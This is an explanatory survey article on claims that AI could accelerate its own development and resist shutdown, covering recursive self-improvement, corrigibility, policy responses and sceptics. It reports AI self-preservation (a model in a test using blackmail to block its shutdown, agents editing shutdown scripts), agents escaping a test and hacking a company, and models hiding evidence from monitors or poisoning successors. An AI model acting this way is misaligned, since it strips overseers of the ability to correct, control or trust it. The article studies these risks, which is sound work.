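# Claims that AI could speed up its own development and resist shutdown: the arguments and the evidence

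## What the two claims say and where they came from

Much of the argument over whether artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe rests on two claims. The first is that AI systems doing AI research could sharply accelerate progress in AI. The second is that such systems might act to prevent people from switching them off. The acceleration claim dates from the 1960s and the shutdown claim, in its present form, from the 2000s. For most of their history, both were about machines that nobody knew how to build, but they are now about commercial products. Each claim has a modest version that few specialists dispute and a drastic version that many dispute, and much of the disagreement arises because people hear one version when the speaker means the other.

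### How developers build a model, and what an agent is

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Its core is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers that turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The model's behaviour emerges from training. Engineers choose the network's design, the data and the training procedure, but they do not write the behaviour line by line.

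Training starts with pretraining, in which developers run an enormous body of text and code through the network. At each point, the network predicts the next fragment, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the network's numbers to slightly improve similar predictions. After weeks or months of this on thousands of chips, the network has broad knowledge but does not consistently follow instructions.

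In post-training, developers train the model on examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, such as fixing a bug, a grader scores the attempt, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader can be a person, a program that runs tests, or another model. Training rewards what the grader measures, which may differ from what the developers want. Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on that year's International AI Safety Report, describes improvements in capability as coming increasingly from post-training.

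The company's staff, and sometimes outsiders, then test what the model can do and how it behaves. Two problems with these tests recur throughout the debate. The first is limited external validity, which means that a result may not hold outside the test conditions. The second is evaluation awareness, which means that a model detects that it is probably being tested. Its behavior in the test can then be a poor guide to its behavior elsewhere.

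An agent is an AI model that acts over many steps through tools such as a command line, files or email. Software around the model, called the harness, carries out each action, returns the result and lets the model choose the next step until a stopping rule ends the run. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) point out in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 research papers, that people can inspect and edit a harness directly, and that an agent can edit it too. Because the stopping rules are part of the harness, an agent with enough access can change the rules meant to stop it.

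How much of this work could AI systems take over? Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, report on a workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, held in July 2025. They arrange the tasks of AI research as a ladder:

- Software and hardware engineering: writing and debugging code, managing computing clusters, designing chips.
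- Conducting experiments: implementing them, gathering the data and analysing it.
- Ideation: proposing experiments and working out what the results mean.
- Strategy and leadership: choosing directions, setting priorities and coordinating the whole.

Research engineers do most of the work on the lower two rungs, and research scientists do most of it on the upper two. Many of the routine tasks in building a model are on the lower rungs, such as filtering training data, writing practice tasks for reinforcement learning and watching a training run for crashes. AI systems already do some of these. For full automation, they would also have to do the work on the top rungs and work unaided for much longer. The usual measure of how long a model can work unaided is its time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. Toner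 and colleagues think a high degree of automation would probably require AI systems to work reliably on tasks that take people several months or more.

### From faster research to an intelligence explosion

AI R&D (research and development) automation means using AI systems to design, code, test and improve AI systems. The modest form of the acceleration claim is that this automation speeds up the work. Toner and colleagues report that some observers regard this as no stranger than the move from machine code to modern programming languages, or from paper to spreadsheets.

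Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems help build better systems, which then help build still better ones. The term applies whether or not humans are part of the loop. The philosopher Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, also uses it broadly, whether people still do almost all the work or none of it, and whether the gains explode or soon taper off. On this usage, "recursive self-improvement has begun" is a fairly weak claim, because it is true as soon as a company uses one model to help build the next.

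The drastic form is the intelligence explosion, an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. For the modest form to lead to this, AI has to automate all or nearly all of the research, and the research has to keep producing enough progress as the easy discoveries run out. Economists express the second condition with r, the returns to research effort. After full automation, progress accelerates if r is above 1, which means that AI researchers improve faster than new ideas become harder to find. A company could therefore automate all of its research and still see no explosion. An explosion inside a company also wouldn't immediately transform the world outside it. Participants at the CSET workshop disagreed about whether a system that excels at AI research would also be good at work such as manufacturing or drug discovery without large amounts of new data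 from those fields.

Chen and colleagues make a different distinction. Their survey covers papers from 2024 to mid-2026 that use similar labels (self-refine, self-reward, self-play, self-evolve), and it sorts them by what counts as "better" and who decides. In bounded self-refinement, a system improves against a fixed evaluator outside itself, as when an agent rewrites a program until it passes a given set of tests. This process tends to stabilize. In open-ended recursive self-improvement, the system changes the evaluator too. An agent that rewrote both the program and the tests, with no outside check on either, could keep "improving" indefinitely by its own standards while getting worse by anyone else's.

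They also ask how much people are still involved, and distinguish three arrangements. In the first, a person reviews every change. In the second, an automatic signal drives the improvement, while people audit the results and decide what to release. In the third, the closed loop, the system generates, checks and applies its own changes with no human review. Nearly all the surveyed papers study bounded self-refinement, mostly in the second arrangement. Only 60 of the 1,250 papers deal with the theory, limits and safety of self-improvement as a whole. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the survey covers work inside the leading companies, where the loop is likely to be closest to closed, only so far as the companies publish it.

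"Bounded" describes the evaluator, not the rate of progress. If a company's researchers set the goals and its agents pursue them against fixed measures, the process is bounded but might still move very fast. Chen and colleagues say that none of the theoretical limits in their survey caps what bounded improvement could achieve under human direction.

### From a missed instruction to a system nobody can stop

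Shutdown resistance is behaviour by which an AI system prevents or delays its own shutdown after someone has asked the system to allow it. Self-preservation is a broader term for behaviour that prevents, delays or reverses a system's shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining. Both terms describe behaviour without assuming a motive. An agent without anything like a fear of death may still disable a shutdown script because the script would stop it from finishing a task, or because it has misread its instructions.

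The modest form of the shutdown claim is that some models resist shutdown in some situations. One well-documented example is enough to establish this. The drastic form concerns loss of control, in which developers can no longer reliably predict, steer or stop an AI system. This claim goes much further than the first, because a model that edits a shutdown script during an experiment is still running on a machine whose owner can cut the power.

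The philosopher Thorstad (2026) gives the most exact statement of the drastic form in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. He asks whether it is difficult to design an agent that meets three conditions. The agent must shut down on request when its actions would otherwise lead to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably final. It must not try to prevent the request in those circumstances, and it must otherwise pursue its goals competently. The last condition keeps the problem from being trivial, since a program that does nothing is easy to switch off. The restriction to catastrophic circumstances matters as much, because immediate obedience is not always best. For example, an agent halfway through moving a hospital's records might do more damage by halting than by finishing. Thorstad does not expect sceptics to contest the modest form, but he doubts that we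 can learn much about the drastic form from evidence for the modest one.

### The origins of both ideas

The acceleration claim goes back to I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing during the Second World War. Good (1962) imagined teaching a machine how it was built and asking it to design a larger and more economical one, after which he expected "an explosive development in science". His famous version of the claim, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. He reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", leaving human intelligence far behind.

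Good's argument is short and relies heavily on the word "unquestionably". Even if a machine can design a better one, the next might be only slightly better or take a long time to build. His definition also starts the process with a machine that beats people at everything, whereas the present dispute is about systems that are better at some tasks than others and take over research piece by piece. His paper opens by declaring that human survival depends on building such a machine early. But he added the proviso that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control, and he remarked that hardly anyone outside science fiction raised the point. He also discussed a story in which a machine refuses to design its successor for fear of losing its job. In that story, a machine's resistance to being replaced holds back the development of better machines. Good thought development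 would continue anyway, since the machine could improve itself gradually instead.

The phrase "recursive self-improvement" came later. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's work of 2001 and 2007, where it had a narrower meaning than it does now. It meant improvement that increases a system's capacity to improve, rather than its performance on some task.

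The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the shutdown claim its modern form. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) described drives to protect oneself, acquire resources and guard one's goals. His example in a talk that March, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), was a robot built to play chess. He argued that because the robot can't play chess when it is off, a sufficiently capable one will resist being turned off, even though nobody told it to survive. He expected the same robot to try to improve itself, so his argument contained both claims. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he recalled audience members at his lectures standing up, red in the face, to object.

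*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) generalized the idea into the thesis of instrumental convergence, which is that the same intermediate goals, such as staying in operation, serve many different final goals. So an agent may have a reason to stay in operation even if it places no value on its own survival.

If that is right, someone has to work out how to build a system that lacks the incentive. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) called such a system "corrigible" and listed four requirements for it. It must tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive them. It should repair safety measures that break, or at least report the breakage. It must also preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it modifies itself or creates new systems. They wrote that the systems of their day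 posed no such problem, since a programmer who found a bug could stop the program and change it. The difficulty would begin with agents capable enough to consider disabling the shutdown code, persuading the programmers not to press the shutdown button, or building new agents that had no button.

### Why people join the claims

Neither claim implies the other. AI systems could speed up research tenfold and still stop whenever a technician asked, and a model could sabotage its shutdown script even if AI progress had stalled. People connect the two claims because fast, automated research would leave humans less time and less insight to notice a system that resists correction. Ord adds that a single such system, working on its successors, could deliberately corrupt all of them. The fourth requirement of Soares and colleagues would rule this out.

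### From speculation to public dispute, 2025–2026

In May 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, released Claude 4 with a system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests of a new model. Thorstad recalls that one experiment caused a stir. Fictional emails let the model infer that a supervisor meant to shut it down at five o'clock and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Further experiments followed, including one by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues on thirteen leading models, and people debating the shutdown claim now had transcripts to argue over.

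The acceleration claim took longer to reach the public. The CSET workshop in July 2025 brought together people from the leading companies, government, universities and civil society. They differed widely on how likely an intelligence explosion was, but broadly agreed that one was possible and warranted preparation. When Toner and colleagues published their report in January 2026, OpenAI had already announced the goal of a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Toner and colleagues wrote that the prospect was still almost unheard of in many circles outside such companies.

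In June 2026, the Anthropic Institute published *When AI builds itself*, an essay describing a progression from chatbots through coding agents to a possible future stage, "closing the loop", in which agents build and train their successors. The essay acknowledged that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of humans losing control. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the company reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into its production codebase as of May, and argued that a verifiable way to pause AI development worldwide should exist before the loop closes. A newsletter article that month, *RSI Is the New AGI*, describes a surge in use of the phrase "recursive self-improvement" on social media in response.

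By then, researchers were writing many papers about self-improvement. Of the papers that Chen and colleagues had gathered by early July, 74% dated from 2026. Some scholars raised doubts that same year. Thorstad argued that the case for a catastrophic shutdown problem rests on assumptions nobody has yet defended properly. Ord, who takes the dangers of recursive self-improvement (RSI) seriously, showed in August that the most extreme kind of runaway growth is harder to reach than it had seemed from recent models. Meanwhile, OpenAI had started using the term. The software developer Willison (2026) noticed that one of two OpenAI essays on the subject used the abbreviation RSI without expanding it, and guessed that it was the company's "new AGI", after artificial general intelligence, the industry's older name for its goal.

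## The case that both dangers are real

The people who take both claims seriously include academic computer scientists, economists, former employees of the AI companies and the people who run those companies. They disagree sharply about what to do, but they share an argument that joins the two claims. It has five premises:

1. AI systems are taking over the work of AI research, and may do nearly all of it within a few years.
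2. This automation may compound, because better AI systems amount to a larger and faster research workforce, which then builds better systems.
3. As people drop out of the loop, they lose both the opportunity and the skill to notice faults.
4. Some AI systems may have aims that their developers did not intend, and may resist correction.
5. If such systems do the research, they could pass those aims on to their successors or operate beyond their developers' reach.

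The conclusion is that developers could lose control of highly capable systems, and that this could happen too fast for anyone to respond.

Most disputes over the two claims are about individual premises. Measurements of how much research AI systems already do bear on premise 1. The economists' dispute over r, the returns to research effort, and the dispute over whether computing power would run short are both about premise 2. The theory of instrumental convergence and the shutdown experiments bear on premise 4. Premises 3 and 5 depend on how AI systems behave in real use and how well developers can detect that behavior. The charge that the warnings are marketing bears mostly on premise 1, because the companies supply most of the figures.

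Refuting one premise doesn't necessarily refute the rest. If progress never accelerates, people could still lose track of research that AI systems carry out at a steady pace, though they would have longer to catch up. If every AI system obeys its owner, an intelligence explosion would still give that owner enormous power. Loss of control is the most demanding part of the argument, since it requires premises 3, 4 and 5 to all be true.

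### How automated research could feed on itself

The fullest statement of the case is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026). The paper has 22 authors, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern neural networks. Some of those giving the warning, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jack Clark of Anthropic, work at companies that are trying to automate AI research.

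They focus on software, meaning the data, algorithms and code behind AI systems, because a company can put an improved system to work on research almost at once, while better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction.

Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million to allow for a tenfold error in either direction. The leading companies now employ thousands of researchers. To get this estimate, they divide the roughly 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate each day by the number they expect one researcher's working day to require. They put that number at about 500,000, which is what models produced in runs of up to eight hours on a benchmark of AI research tasks. They assume that AI systems as good as expert researchers would cost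 about as much to run as today's models. They also count all of OpenAI's capacity for running models, which would leave none for customers.

After full automation, they estimate, even the present pace of efficiency gains would multiply the AI workforce a hundredfold over months or years, whereas the American research workforce took seven decades to grow that much. They also argue that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers, or if they worked at a tenth of the speed. This suggests that a much larger workforce would speed up progress, but losing nine-tenths of a team usually hurts more than a tenfold expansion helps, because the newcomers duplicate one another's work or wait for the same machines.

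Chan and colleagues name four frictions that could prevent an explosion: ideas get harder to find, computing power and data are limited, some tasks may be hard to automate, and some processes are slow, such as training runs that can take three months or more. They find that the limited evidence on the first friction favours an explosion, while the evidence on computing power is mixed. They have no direct evidence on slow processes. They conclude that an explosion is possible, and that current productivity gains have not reached the threshold for one but are probably approaching it.

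Daniel Kokotajlo used to forecast AI progress at OpenAI and now leads the AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit. On 30 September, he told a US Senate subcommittee that he would guess about a 50% chance of AI systems fully automating the research process by the end of 2028 (published text: Kokotajlo (2026), *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). Such systems would settle premise 1 but leave premise 2 open. Chan and colleagues reach a similar date by extending the recent trend in time horizons, which suggests that AI systems will complete research projects lasting several months by mid-2028. They call such extrapolations tentative. They also cite Kokotajlo's earlier work alongside the calculation, so the two dates are not fully independent.

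### How people could lose sight of the work

Kokotajlo compared today's researchers to managers with AI employees. After full automation, he said, they would be more like the board of directors of a company whose entire staff is AI, and would depend on AI-written explanations to know what was happening. He quoted Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Premise 3 could come true this way without anyone deciding to give up control. Each engineer would save time by reading summaries, and after a few years nobody would have the practice needed to check them against the code.

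Checking is also getting harder for reasons that have nothing to do with busy engineers. Kokotajlo gave the senators three:

- Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.
- Developers have been able to follow much of a model's thinking by reading its chain of thought, the working it writes out before answering, and this is becoming less reliable.
- Models are becoming so good at hacking that a misaligned one, meaning one whose aims differ from its developers', might hide the evidence.

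An obvious remedy is to have AI systems monitor other AI systems, but Chan and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to do this reliably.

Premise 5 describes two ways unnoticed faults could lead to a loss of control. One is through successors. A misaligned system could deliberately "poison" the development of the next one, as Chan and colleagues put it, but a fault could also spread without any plan. For example, a model that tends to cut corners might write the tests that grade its successor in training. If the tests fail to catch cut corners, the training rewards them, and the successor may cut more. Anthropic describes a similar process in *When AI builds itself*, where today's rare misalignments grow more frequent and less understood with each generation until people lose control. Anthropic also allows for the opposite outcome, in which well-aligned models find safety methods that people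 have missed, or are wise enough to halt development if they don't find any.

The other way is escape. A developer can cut the power to a machine it owns, but not to copies of a system running on computers it can't find. Chan and colleagues think that more capable systems might form persistent networks outside their operators' infrastructure, and that the worst outcome could be human extinction. Their example is the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents got out of a test and hacked into another company. They give no comparable example of a system corrupting its successor, so there is currently much less evidence for that half of premise 5.

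The incident also alarmed Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worried that within 6 to 12 months, a group of more capable agents with similar faults could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He presented this as a fear about where current trends lead, not a calculated forecast.

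### Two dangers that do not require disobedience

Loss of oversight is one of three risks that Chan and colleagues describe. The other two could arise even if AI systems did exactly what their owners asked.

The first danger is that AI progress could outrun society's ability to adapt. This would be worst where AI speeds up a threat more than the defence against it. Both sides of a cyberattack are mostly digital, so defenders with good AI might keep pace. Defence might lag in biology even if AI helped design viruses and vaccines equally fast, because a virus copies itself and spreads, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to one person at a time. Models capable of biological design might also arrive before good safeguards against misuse.

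An intelligence explosion could also erode checks on power. Courts, legislatures, rival companies and rival states can restrain one another only while none of them can vastly outthink the rest. A state with a modest lead might use an intelligence explosion to gain a decisive military advantage, and rivals who foresaw this might threaten or attack it first. Within a country, a leader who wants to seize power has always needed officials and soldiers to cooperate, and automating the work of the state would leave fewer people who could refuse.

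Chan and colleagues grant that none of this is certain. AI systems may become superhuman in mathematics or hacking long before they are superhuman in general, which would give society more time. Even generally superhuman systems would have to wait for experiments, specialised materials and regulators. AI could also speed up safety research, or spread so widely that nobody gains a lasting advantage. They argue for acting now because the stakes are high and time is short, but they do not estimate how probable any of these outcomes is.

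### What Chan and colleagues ask of governments

The first of their three priorities is visibility. Companies use their newest systems internally before releasing them, and Chan and colleagues find that existing reporting rules mostly miss this use or don't specify what to report. They suggest that governments consider requiring companies to report standard figures on how much AI systems contribute to research, how quickly AI efficiency improves, who oversees the systems doing research and what goes wrong. Companies would also report how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and AI labour, because economists need those figures to estimate r. Outside auditors could work inside the companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors do at power plants.

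The second is to develop ways of steering and constraining an intelligence explosion. Governments could make further development conditional on good monitoring, or limit how much capabilities may rise in a given period. They could prepare to pause particular research workloads in a data centre, require companies to test some systems on networks with no outside connection, and fund methods for checking that other countries are keeping to an agreement. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could abuse these powers by slowing every company except its favourite.

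The third is to prepare society to adapt, since legal and physical safeguards can take years to build. This includes emergency plans for a loss of control or a collapse in employment, medical defences against engineered diseases, and limits on how governments themselves use AI. Citizens' groups would also need timely access to capable AI to detect and contest abuses.

These proposals would give governments the means to slow AI research, but they do not call for halting it now. People who accept the danger disagree about whether to do so.

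### Those who want a halt or a ban

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank founded in 2014, organised an open letter in 2023 asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In *We must pressure AI companies*, FLI's director of policy, Brakel (2026), made a more specific demand, urging countries to make companies immediately limit recursive self-improvement until research has made it safe. He also asked governments to invest in ways of checking how others are using their AI chips (hardware verification), so that a future deal could include both the United States and China. He said private companies "cannot be trusted to police themselves".

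The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers helped write *Corrigibility*, wants an international ban on building superintelligence, meaning AI that is far more capable than people in every area. Its leading figures argue that nobody knows how to control such a system, so it would make little difference whether a careful company or a reckless one built it first.

The AI Futures Project takes a conditional position. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues for pausing AI R&D as soon as possible to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious. The United States would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks fail and China seems determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing, and look for ways to slow China down.

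### Those who build the systems and propose pacing

Pacing means slowing the rate at which AI capabilities improve without stopping the work. Employees of the leading AI companies publicly supported the idea on 28 July 2026 in a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives were among the signatories. OpenAI supported the statement and said, in a response quoted by Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, that the world may need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

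By September Amodei thought the time had come. His reasons were that AI's growing role in building AI had sped up progress since about the summer, and that the Hugging Face incident had shown how badly a group of agents could behave. He proposed that each company give outside evaluators roughly the same access as an employee, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for its competitors.

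At the end of November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlined a US law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. He thinks it would be dangerous for any company to let AI systems build successor after successor with no human involvement, but he doesn't want to ban routine uses of AI in AI research. To separate the two, he would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models (Lifland quotes the passage at length). The wait would lengthen each turn of the loop in premise 2 and give people time to study a model before it helped to build the next one.

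Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up the trained network. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, in a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). The company also adopted a shorter version of the proposed wait. It will hold each new model for 14 days before using it to improve later ones, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026).

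How much time do such measures buy? Lifland reports estimates from his group's model of AI progress, which are medians with wide uncertainty around them:

| Measure | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60–90 days for every new model | about 2 months | about 3.5–5 months |
| Wait of 14 days for every new model | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

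The six-week training delay has a much smaller effect, pushing back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days in the model. Lifland thinks that estimate is slightly too low, but the effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. A waiting period delays the research itself, and does so again with every new model. Amodei had called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. His view is compatible with the model's estimate, since a company may lose much of its lead in six weeks even if the delay barely changes when dangerous systems arrive.

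OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Amodei's second essay. In it, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explains that the limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and that a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The suggested measure is perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which is the worry in premise 3. But Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where that limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke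 the rules.

### Why the builders continue, and how their critics answer

Companies that build AI systems despite the danger usually argue that others will build them anyway. In a passage quoted by Lawfare, Anthropic calls its work "a calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better for companies focused on safety to be at the frontier. Anthropic adds that one company could pause immediately, but that this would mostly change who was in front. A more effective pause would require several leading companies in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each to verify that the others had stopped. That is hard to arrange because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and a company that secretly carried on could take the lead. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position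 to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting, although both would be better off if they cooperated.

Amodei makes the more ambitious claim that a leading company can improve its competitors, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks recruits who choose Anthropic for one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because people would lose its benefits, including cures for diseases. He also thinks a pause would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behaviour from them. In September he compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, and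 argued that with today's models the extra time from a pause would be worth having.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) objects to the race to the top. He argues that by competing for the lead, Anthropic encourages other companies to hurry towards superintelligence as well as to copy its safety practices. That is a poor trade if, as he believes, even the best current practices are woefully inadequate. He also thinks a company can set a good example from second place. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the whole field, and that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading.

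This stems from a disagreement about how much safety work remains. Amodei wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland expects that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, which the United States could not manage alone without losing its lead over China. Amodei estimates that this lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so even a slowdown of one or two years would require China to slow down too, whether by agreement or because it lacked chips. He wants to pursue both, through talks on safety and continued export controls. Lifland also wants an agreement with China, but he would pause before negotiating, while Amodei would keep building during the talks.

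The halt camp also doubts that the companies have slowed down at all. Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk had all endorsed pacing by the time of the Senate hearing, but Kokotajlo told the senators that they had not "meaningfully paced" anything. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each use around half of their computing power for AI R&D, and suggested cutting this to about 10%, which would free the rest for safety research and customers. He also suggested checking whether pacing is real by tracking the two companies' progress towards automated AI research, where the trend lines should bend downwards.

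## The case that the dangers are overstated

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University make the best-developed case against these warnings. They accept that AI is improving quickly, expect this to continue, and think AI will change society on the scale of the industrial revolution. But they doubt that progress in the laboratory can transform society within a few years, and they think people can stay in control without first perfecting the models.

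Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) set out this position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* in November, when they announced a nonprofit research group called STABL. They chart opinions about AI by how seriously a person takes its power to transform society and how seriously that person takes the bottlenecks that slow its effects. Technological determinists take only AI's power seriously, and expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle. Kapoor and colleagues put many AI chief executives in this group, along with some of the industry's strongest critics, who see slowing capabilities as the main way to keep people safe. People in the opposite corner see the bottlenecks clearly but want to protect existing professions and rules from AI. People in the "missing quadrant" take both the technology and the bottlenecks seriously.

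In medicine, a determinist expects superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases soon, while a defender of the status quo answers that clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree about the trials but also ask how to speed them up, for example by testing drugs in computer simulations.

The argument from bottlenecks does not depend on two other sceptical claims that people often confuse with it. One is that the shutdown experiments do not show what people say they show, and the other is that the warnings serve the companies that issue them.

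### Why better models do not quickly change the economy

The argument goes back to *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that Narayanan and Kapoor published in April 2025 with the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They use "normal" to mean that people can keep control of AI and that it will spread through the economy over decades, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, and they stressed in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that the word does not mean mundane or predictable.

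"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes the invention of new AI methods from innovation, which turns methods into products, and adoption, when people and organisations start using them. Each has its own speed limit. For example, electric motors did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station. The gains came after factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and supervised workers.

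Innovation is also slower when mistakes are dangerous or expensive. The game-playing program AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours, because losing a practice game does no harm. Self-driving cars improved through a similar feedback loop, in which better software let them drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data. That took over two decades, because developers could not safely test unreliable software on public roads. Much of an organisation's knowledge is also unwritten, so AI systems may have to learn it separately in each industry or even each company.

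Narayanan gave newer evidence in a July 2026 keynote at a leading machine-learning conference, published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026). His group tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent with 70% accuracy might succeed every time on the same 70% of tasks, which a company could safely give it, or it might fail unpredictably on any task three times in ten, so that someone has to check all its work. He found that none of the agent benchmarks his group examined distinguished between these cases.

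### What the sceptics have conceded

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor rejected "fast takeoff" scenarios. They accepted that recursive self-improvement might speed up AI methods without limit, but thought automation in AI development was more likely to keep growing gradually. They also argued that AI's effects would come slowly however fast the methods improved.

By July 2026, Narayanan was more cautious. He told the conference that the framework was correct "unless and until" some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, made future impacts look very different from past ones. He also said recursive self-improvement was achievable in the laboratory. In November Kapoor and colleagues made measuring progress towards it the first item on STABL's research agenda, partly to get early warning of its effects. This is a substantial concession, since the 2025 argument was supposed to hold however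 fast laboratory progress was.

Narayanan argues that recursive self-improvement, humanlike AI, AI that transforms the economy and superintelligence are separate things, and that none of them implies any of the others. The term "recursive self-improvement" is also ambiguous. A company could say it had achieved it because a model proposed small changes to its own design, tested them automatically and kept those that worked. Narayanan calls this "glorified hyperparameter search", meaning an automated hunt for better training settings, which researchers have done for years. At the other extreme, the term could mean that AI replaces the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people worldwide whose ideas contribute to AI progress. Narayanan expects AI to transform the economy even if models stop improving, because people will gradually remove the barriers to using them, perhaps over a couple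 of decades.

### Research that nobody can score automatically

Sceptics' answer to the first premise, that AI systems are taking over AI research, depends on the kind of research. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable tasks, where a program can check success, and on open-ended ones. Making a training run faster is a verifiable task, but deciding which questions are worth a training run is open-ended.

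In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when data in tables no longer resemble the data a model learned from. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each, with $3,000 of model usage and access to specialised chips for experiments. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

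The agents did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing faults in their computing environment. Yet both graders clearly rejected the papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had started with sensible hypotheses, similar to the original authors', but dropped them after small, weak tests. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of rethinking the research. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Repeating one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software around the model produced similar failures.

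Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders, who had their own answers to the same questions, knew that AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that they do not know how much of AI development depends on open-ended research. If most progress comes from improving measurable quantities, agents could speed it up greatly without ever writing a good paper. Agents might also get better at open-ended research. The AI reviewers noticed many of the same faults as the human graders, and if they can reliably tell good research from bad, developers could use their judgments to train agents to do better research. Kirgis and colleagues could not check whether the reviewers can do this, because both papers were bad.

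Newer results from stronger models are mixed. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (running finished models). Those failures were in engineering, so open-endedness is not the only thing that makes research hard for agents.

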